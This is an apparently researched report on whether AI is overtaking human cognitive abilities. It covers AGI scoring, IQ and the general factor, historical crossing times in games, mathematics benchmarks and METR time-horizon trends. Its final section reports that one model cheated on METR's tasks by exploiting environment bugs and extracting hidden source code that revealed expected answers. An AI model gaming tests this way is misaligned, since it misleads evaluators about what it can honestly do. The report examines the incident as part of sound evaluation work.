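# Are AI systems on track to surpass humans across most cognitive domains, and is human intelligence stagnating?

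## What would it mean for AI to surpass humans across most cognitive domains?

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human intelligence mostly by giving both the same kinds of test, such as examination questions, programming exercises, reasoning puzzles and measures of memory. AI scores have climbed steeply since about 2020. *Are People Actually Getting Dumber?* (Vartan, 2026) traces the history of human scores to the Binet test, which appeared in France just over a hundred years ago. Average human scores then rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect, before they flattened or fell in several countries. Whether AI will surpass people "across most cognitive domains" therefore depends on how both sets of scores change, and on which people and domains are compared.

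An ability's level and its rate of improvement are separate facts. Pocket calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for half a century without getting closer to them in other domains, while a system well below people today may pass them soon if it improves fast enough. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the broad cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. It scores two OpenAI language models across ten cognitive domains, with 100% meaning a match in all ten. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, a gain of roughly 15 percentage points a year. These figures are now dated, but straight-line projections from them should be treated with caution because both models scored zero in long-term storage of new information, and a rising total doesn't show when that domain will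 start to improve.

### Tasks, domains and general ability

A domain is a family of tasks that call on related skills. Mathematics is a domain, for example, and solving a given equation is one of its tasks. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a review of how researchers test AI systems, defines a cognitive ability as the property of an individual that lets it perform well over a range of information-processing tasks. General intelligence is then the ability that covers all such tasks.

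Success at a task does not prove that an AI system has the broader ability the task is meant to test. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data even if the system has no general capacity to reason. Inferring ability from performance is safer with people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI systems are often uneven ("jagged" in the AI literature), with very high ability in some domains and low ability in others.

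When an AI system's abilities are uneven, whether it surpasses humans in "most domains" depends on how the domains are defined and counted. Hendrycks and colleagues used ten: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-5's average score was above half, at 57%, but it earned full marks in only two of the ten (mathematics, and reading and writing). Hendrycks and colleagues divide mathematics into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. If they had counted those as five separate domains, GPT-5 would have had full marks in six of fourteen.

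Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because excellence in one domain can make up for a complete lack of ability in another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages governed by an exponent *p*, where *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores weigh more heavily, and in the limit only the weakest domain counts. When he averaged the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, GPT-5's score dropped to 24%. This is a reasonable way to score generality, though Fourati calls the strictest versions excessively punitive because a zero in one domain pulls the whole score towards zero. It is also stricter than the word "most" requires, since a system could surpass people in eight domains out of ten, fail badly in the other two, and still surpass them in most domains.

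### Benchmarks and the choice of human reference

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on that benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts saturation at scores above 90%, where a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. The paper measures this by the spread (standard deviation) of scores among models released at about the same time. As the spread approaches zero, the benchmark stops showing which model is better. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, and the old human baseline does not apply to it.

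Whether an AI system counts as surpassing humans can depend on which people it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, a system that answers 72 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly could outscore one group of people but not another.

| Human reference | Human score | Verdict on a system that scores 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 38 | Far above human level |
| Typical trained professional | 71 | At human level |
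| Best living person | 94 | Well below human level |
| Organised group of specialists, with software and a week to work | 99 | Well below human level |

Two people who disagree about whether AI has "passed humans" on this benchmark may both have the facts right. Each row suits a different purpose. The second row matters to an employer thinking of replacing one employee, while a forecast of AI's effect on scientific research needs to consider the fourth, because scientists work in groups and use tools. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult as their comparison and expressly excluded the combined knowledge of all such adults. They describe their target as human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, scores definitions partly on whether they specify which people AI is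 compared with, and it gives theirs a high score for this.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites results from GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Experts in the relevant field averaged about 70%, while leading models scored 85–88%. Those models had surpassed the average expert on this test, but the comparison doesn't show how they would fare against the best expert or several experts working together.

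Romero and colleagues propose replacing labels such as "average person" and "expert" with a scale that rates a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could answer it. If that share is *p*, the question's level is −log(*p*). With base-10 logarithms, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one in 100,000 can answer, or about 80,000 people alive today, is at level 5. "Human level" then becomes a position in a distribution, so one can say that a system exceeds 99% of people but falls short of the top 1%. The data are the weak point because nobody has tested a sample of the whole world on these questions. Romero and colleagues instead had a language model estimate worldwide success rates from the results of narrower groups, such as pupils who sit international school tests.

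### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score (from "intelligence quotient") places a person relative to a norm group, the sample of people whom the test's publisher used to set the scale. Psychologists fix the norm group's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, so

IQ = 100 + 15 × (number of standard deviations above the norm group's average).

Someone 0.4 standard deviations above average has an IQ of 106. Someone a full standard deviation below has 85.

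This construction makes IQ useful for ranking people within a generation but not, on its own, for comparing generations. Imagine a test on which the norm group of 1990 averaged 30 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5, and a matching group in 2020 averaged 32. If the publisher sets new norms in 2020, the average IQ that year is 100 by definition, just as it was in 1990. The gain shows up only if the 2020 group is scored against the 1990 norms. Two extra answers are 0.4 standard deviations, so the group's average IQ comes out at 106. Even that calculation assumes that the questions measure the same ability in both groups. The rankings within each generation can still be sound. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, note that James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, made this point about his own findings.

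The alternative is a criterion-referenced scale, which counts something fixed. Romero and colleagues' example is how many two-digit numbers a person can remember. Such a scale can measure change over time and applies to a machine as easily as to a person. But its units differ from one domain to the next, so nobody can say how many remembered numbers equal one step in reasoning.

An IQ score is harder to interpret for an AI system than for a person. A score of 130 would mean that the system answered as many questions correctly as a person two standard deviations above average. A person's score also helps predict how well they do on other mental tasks, but those predictions rest on correlations that psychologists found among people, which may not hold for AI systems.

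### The positive manifold, *g* and the CHC abilities

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on all the others, however different the tests look, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Charles Spearman reported it in 1904. John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and, as Deary and colleagues recount, found positive correlations in all of them. The correlations are far from perfect, and many people with large vocabularies are poor at mental rotation. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI, treating models as people and benchmarks as tests. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. He warns that this partly reflects when the models were released, because early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, unlike a sample of people.

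Psychologists extract *g*, the general factor, from the positive manifold, usually by finding the single weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people. In a varied set of tests, *g* accounts for about 40% of those differences, sometimes more. Ten tests would give a figure of 40% if every pair correlated at one third. The statistic is reliable, since two different sets of tests yield nearly the same *g*, but its cause is unknown. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that, on the most common interpretation, *g* reflects a real attribute that causes good performance. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* sets out the rival "sampling" account, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes and this overlap alone produces the correlations. If the sampling account is right,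 *g* summarises how abilities go together in people, and there is no single quantity that a machine could have more or less of.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is the most widely used classification of human abilities. It has three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as associative memory, at the base. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities: acquired knowledge (crystallised ability), reasoning on unfamiliar problems (fluid ability), working memory, learning efficiency, retrieval fluency, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. Hendrycks and colleagues derived their ten AI domains from CHC theory. The theory is less settled than its name suggests. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, recalls in *Carroll's Three-Stratum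 (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that the joint label dates from 1999 and served a practical need of test publishers. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain, while Carroll thought it might have a biological basis but conceded that nobody had shown this. McGrew now prefers the plural, "CHC theories". The broad abilities are the useful part for a comparison with AI, because researchers can test them one at a time without settling the argument about *g*.

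### Why the human trend matters

The gap between people and machines can close because machines improve or because people decline, and popular writers often combine the two. The Patriot Post's *As AI Gets Smarter, Humans Get Dumber* (2026), from a partisan American outlet, blames falling test scores largely on phones and on children who outsource their thinking to AI. The Next Web's *AI is making us faster, more productive, and worse at thinking* (2026) makes a similar pairing in its headline. Burn-Murdoch (2025) is more careful in his newspaper column *Have Humans Passed Peak Brain Power?*, which describes a growing struggle to concentrate and weaker verbal and numerical reasoning over about a decade, but acknowledges that the biology of the brain has not changed.

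The size and timing of the falls in IQ scores count against the simplest version of this story. *IQ scores are falling but, no, we're not growing more stupid*, published in Psyche, reports that Flynn projected a fall of around seven IQ points over thirty years in the Nordic countries. That is a little under half a standard deviation in a generation, or about half a point in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A decline at that pace would hardly change when AI surpasses humans, if it does. AI also cannot have started some of the Nordic falls, because they began in the mid-1990s, long before people could use chatbots to write essays.

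AI could still add to a decline that began for other reasons. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model how fast-growing AI capability changes the way people's fluid and crystallised abilities develop and contribute to each other. AI strengthens or erodes human ability in the model, depending on the parameter values assumed. They present lasting decline as a hypothesis to explore with the model, because existing studies of AI use cover short periods and do not establish that any loss persists after people stop using AI.

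The remaining questions are how fast AI is improving, whether human intelligence is stagnating, and whether the two can be measured on the same scale.

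## Which human abilities has AI matched or passed, and how long did each take?

AI can match a weak human performer years before it matches the best one, and the delay depends partly on how far apart those two people are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that the gap is very small in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and a long stretch of line to their right. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences between them, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex blog essay about the claim, adds that two people also look almost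 identical when measured by number of neurons or amount of evolutionary work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a prediction about speed. *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes him as expecting AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and more again to reach the village idiot. He expected it to pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". This prediction doesn't follow automatically, because two brains with similar designs can take very different amounts of engineering to match. Yudkowsky's essay gives no crossing time, but he held a similar view about speed. In 2025 he conceded on social media that he had underestimated the distance, though he pointed out that it amounted to less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

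### Board games and photographs

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely pace of AI, thinks the range of human ability is wide. The group's *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. It also cites a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in which a third of entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. Similar brains can differ this much because harmful mutations arise in every generation. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't show how hard the machine would be to improve. A brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but an AI developer could not conclude from this that the step between them is small.

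The group also dated AI's passage through the human range in several domains. Four of them have full case studies.

| Domain | First program to beginner level | Beginner to top human level | Years to cross | What counted as the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | About 4 years | About 1956 to 1994 | About 38 | Six draws with the world champion |
| Chess | About 0 years | 1957 to 2006 | About 49 | Top engine's rating passed the top human rating |
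| Go | Under 19 years | Before 1987 to 2017 | Over 30 | A win over the top-ranked player |
| Image classification | Over 14 years | 2012 to 2015 | 3 | Fewer errors than one practised annotator |

Chess has the best measure of skill, the Elo rating, which rises or falls with a player's results. Someone rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, or about 0.91 for a 400-point lead. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at around 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. It uses a start date of 1957, when a program was rated about 800 according to a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Its end date is 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902, rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. *A closer look at chess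 scalings (into the past)* gives 2005, when another engine, Shredder 9, passed human level. By AI Impacts' dates, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human, or 40 if the Deep Blue match is used as the end date.

Nothing in those ratings suggests that progress sped up sharply near the human ceiling. Engines gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best had a rating of 3558. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because engines earn their later ratings mostly against other engines. AI took decades to pass through the human range because that range is about 2,000 points wide.

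The dates for Go are rougher. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could establish only that programs had passed beginners by 1987, and even that date relies on informed guesses, because early programs did not play in rated tournaments. She dates their passing of the best human players to May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to settle who is stronger, so Grace points to a later version, from October 2017, that won 89 games out of 100 against the May version. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half against him.

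The evidence for draughts is weaker for both the start and end dates. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers beginner-level play in 1956 partly from a story that IBM's share price rose when shareholders saw the program. It dates champion-level play to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat him in a match. AI Impacts calls the data somewhat unreliable, but no plausible correction would reduce the 38-year span to a few years.

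The three-year figure for image classification depends much more on which people are chosen for comparison. In the ImageNet task, a person or system guesses five categories for a photograph and scores if one is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) defines "beginner" performance as the median of five people, the researchers and some friends, which was a 19% error rate. Its "trained human" was the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images, with an error rate of 5.1%. AlexNet passed the beginners in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another system passed the annotator in 2015 with 4.5%. The annotator labelled only 1,500 images, so the 5.1% has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, about the same as the winning margin. Nobody classifies ImageNet photographs for a living either, so the systems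 could not be compared with a top professional, as they could in chess. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reports that people still outperform object-recognition models in real-world use, regardless of the models' scores on the datasets.

AI has taken anywhere from 3 to 49 years to cross the human range, so there is no single speed at which it does this. Draughts and chess programs took far longer to cross the range than to reach it, the reverse of what Bostrom describes, while image classification fits his account well. His defenders can reply that he meant general intelligence and that these are narrow skills. AI Impacts concedes that its best-documented examples are board games. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a critique of single-scale thinking, observes that narrow AI ranks below people on the usual scale of intelligence even when it beats them at its own task, because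 it can do so little else. The historical cases therefore show that AI does not always cross the human range quickly, but they don't show how fast a more general system would cross it.

### Mathematics, from school problems to open ones

Mathematics is a better test of recent systems because its problems range from school exercises to unsolved questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, reports in *FrontierMath* that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 systems were solving extremely hard problems meant only for top human experts.

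The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the strongest school pupils, falls between those two levels. It sets six problems worth 42 points. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28, enough for silver, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of its Gemini model scored 35, enough for gold, working from the ordinary text within the contest's time limit. The contest's coordinators graded that result. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, graded by former medallists it had recruited. Both models failed the sixth problem, while a handful of pupils scored full marks, so AI reached the top tenth of contestants that year but did not pass the best of them.

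FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch's collection of math problems with known answers. At its launch in July 2025, it had 50 problems, and the best system scored about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

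The comparison is inexact because the problem set changed. Epoch's corrections of June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and a correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key is faulty. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors and no system could score on them, the 2025 result would have been closer to 9% of the sound problems, which would explain almost none of the rise. A bigger limitation is that mathematicians already knew every answer, so even a perfect score can show only that AI matched the specialists who wrote the problems, not that it surpassed them.

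Open problems do have that room. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems that Bloom chose from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026, looking for the most significant and difficult. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

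Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) stress in *FrontierMath Erdős* that, unlike in earlier demonstrations, every model faced the same problems under the same budget, so the results include failures as well as successes. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. These attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of that went on failed attempts, and no successful one cost more than $1,384.

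The 3% score is hard to compare with human performance. It represents two solutions, and mathematicians had solved none of the problems when Bloom chose them. The test is also harder than ordinary research because proofs must be formalised in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find a proof but run out of money before formalising it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts the unit distance result among AI's significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. Together with the Erdős scores, this suggests that such contributions are real but still uncommon on a modest budget.

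### OpenAI's own announcements

The largest claims come from OpenAI, and outsiders can check some more fully than others. In August 2026 the company announced ten results with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that Lean removes the need to trust the model, since a proof either compiles or doesn't. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten had been peer reviewed.

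Similar caution was warranted in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that were already in the literature but missing from Bloom's catalogue. This was a useful literature search, but it isn't evidence that AI has passed mathematicians.

OpenAI's far bigger release of October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contains 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list as solved by 29 October, whether by people or by AI, and credits OpenAI's release with many of them. Since Epoch's own attempts had solved five by the start of September, at least a dozen more were solved in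 about eight weeks.

These solutions do not count towards any model's benchmark score, because OpenAI worked outside the test's rules. In September Epoch AI complained that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their best mathematical results. A list of successes can't show how often a system succeeds unless the company also publishes its failures and its spending. The Lean proofs are good evidence that AI can now solve some problems that had defeated mathematicians, but they don't reliably show how it would do on a problem chosen by somebody else, which the Erdős benchmark measures.

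### Persuasion and forecasting

Outside mathematics, the choice of people to compare AI with matters even more, because no proof checker can settle who did better. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are a more convincing measure than a change of opinion in a survey because they cost the donor something. The study puts AI above skilled professionals in those settings, but it gives no crossing time because it does not establish when AI first persuaded as well as an ordinary person.

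A model cannot have memorised the answers to a forecasting contest, because nobody knows them when the entries go in. In the Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for the same future events. The scoring compares the logarithms of their probabilities, which penalises overconfidence heavily. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event, a rival gives 60%, and the event happens, the forecaster gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points, relative to that rival. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster loses 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 69 points.

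ManticAI, a system from a British start-up, finished eighth in the summer 2025 forecasting cup. It beat most of the human entrants, but not the best. Luck matters a good deal in a cup of about sixty questions, so one top-ten finish is weaker evidence than several would be. The result predates the models of 2026, so it probably understates what AI forecasters can do now.

### Have crossing times shortened?

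The time AI takes to cross the range of human ability has not fallen steadily. It took about 38 years in draughts (to 1994), about 49 in chess (to 2006), 3 in image classification (to 2015) and over 30 in Go (to 2017). AI Impacts (2020) adds that the strategy video game StarCraft took about 20 years from beginner to high professional level. Mathematics looks much faster, with a little over two years between the school problems of mid-2024 and the saturation of Tier 4.

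That last figure is too short because of where it starts and finishes. Computers could do arithmetic long before 2024, and counting from simple word problems would give a longer time. The finish is also too early, because a system can saturate a set of problems with known answers without outdoing the best living mathematician. A contributor to the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* suggests that in mathematical research the median person may be much closer to someone who can't do it at all than to the best in the field. If so, the last stretch could be the longest. Measuring only part of the human range can greatly understate the time needed to cross it. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best, but AI Impacts guessed that the full human range would have taken at least a decade.

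A list of completed crossings of the human range also favours short ones. If AI entered that range in some domain in 2012, the domain can be on the list today only if the crossing took 14 years or less. Slower crossings are unfinished, so the list omits them. Robotic handling of objects was one such case when AI Impacts surveyed it. Robots had already reached the low end of the human range on some tasks, but AI Impacts knew of nobody who expected them to reach normal human ability soon.

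The domains where we can date AI matching or passing humans also suit AI training. A game program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, and the proof checker Lean can check a formal proof without a mathematician. Developers have no comparable supply of graded practice for running a clinic or raising a child. Persuasion and forecasting are partial exceptions because their feedback is slower and noisier, and AI's results there suggest that quick grading isn't essential. However, both still consist of producing words or numbers on request, which language models do best.

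Crossing times have probably shortened for work of that kind. Chess and draughts each needed their own program, but developers can now apply a single general model to olympiad problems, forecasts and arguments, so progress on the model can carry over to many domains at once. The two years taken in mathematics are much longer than Bostrom's "few moments", but his estimate was closer there than the history of chess would have suggested.

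## How fast is general AI capability rising?

Measuring the overall progress of general AI models means combining results from many tasks, and two measures try to do this. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length has doubled every three to seven months, depending on which years and tasks are included. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. The ECI has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, clearly faster than before.

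### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method for estimating it, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer), take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

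They then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. People failed 272 of their 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more, and these failures don't count towards a task's length. For 21 tasks without human timings, researchers estimated the length.

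Each AI system attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The curve is S-shaped and falls from left to right when *p* is plotted against the logarithm of *t*.

An imaginary model might succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are then 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by four. The curve with *h* = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly, giving a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour. Real results scatter around the curve, so METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It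 also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so each task in a family of nine counts a third as much as a task on its own.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it works unattended. One of the method's main authors corrected that misreading in a January note from METR (2026), and added that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when AI systems complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't imply even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

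### Growth from minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which gives new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that release and the last two from later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
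| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (preview) | At least 16 hours |

The Mythos figure comes from *When AI builds itself* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, or one doubling every four and a half months. The individual values are much less certain than they appear in the table. For example, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to just over twelve.

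METR calculates its doubling times by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against model release date. The doubling time depends heavily on the year the fit starts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (about 4 months) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (about 3 months) | 17 times |

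The estimates differ partly because growth appears to have sped up, so a trend line that includes the slower early years is less steep. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. But the later periods contain few models. Only 11 models in the new release were the best available when they came out, and the fit since 2024 uses only some of those.

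The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's old task set and 131 on its new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend line. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found an even shorter doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a separate programming benchmark. They suspect that its creators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take people, which would make weaker models look worse and improvement look faster. The four-month figure is the safest guide to recent growth, since it covers the whole period from GPT-4 onwards and depends less on a handful of models than the three-month one.

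A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The paper's method was also better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the calculation.

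This affects how to interpret the minutes more than whether AI improved. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and their rescaled trend was almost identical to the one METR's approach produces. METR's chart therefore tracks ability on these tasks well, even where the minutes are misleading.

### Too few long tasks

Testing the strongest models requires long tasks, and METR has few. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had times from people who completed the task for only five and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* questions the estimates because METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard one.

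A shortage of tasks at one length can distort the whole curve. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR first put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the curve down. Only 14 samples covered one to four hours, so a few different tasks could have changed the result noticeably.

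The fitting procedure can also distort the calculation. In a March 2026 correction, METR (2026) explained that its procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls more gradually through the long tasks, so the mistake inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty cut recent estimates by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

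Other reasonable choices have larger effects. If METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9. This is because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how few tasks there are.

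Errors in the estimated task lengths are a more serious problem for the trend. If every length were wrong by the same factor, all the horizons would shift together and the doubling time wouldn't change. But METR thinks it has probably overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This would inflate the newest models' horizons but not GPT-4's. METR's rough correction would reduce the leading horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were cut by 60%, horizons would still have doubled every five and a half months since GPT-4, faster than the seven-month trend.

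### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested on the same basic setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, using its usual method of scoring cheating attempts as failures. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

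The lowest figure is the best guide to how often the model does a task as asked. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that this figure puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 but behind Mythos. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Because METR used the trend to help interpret this result, the result isn't independent evidence for the trend.

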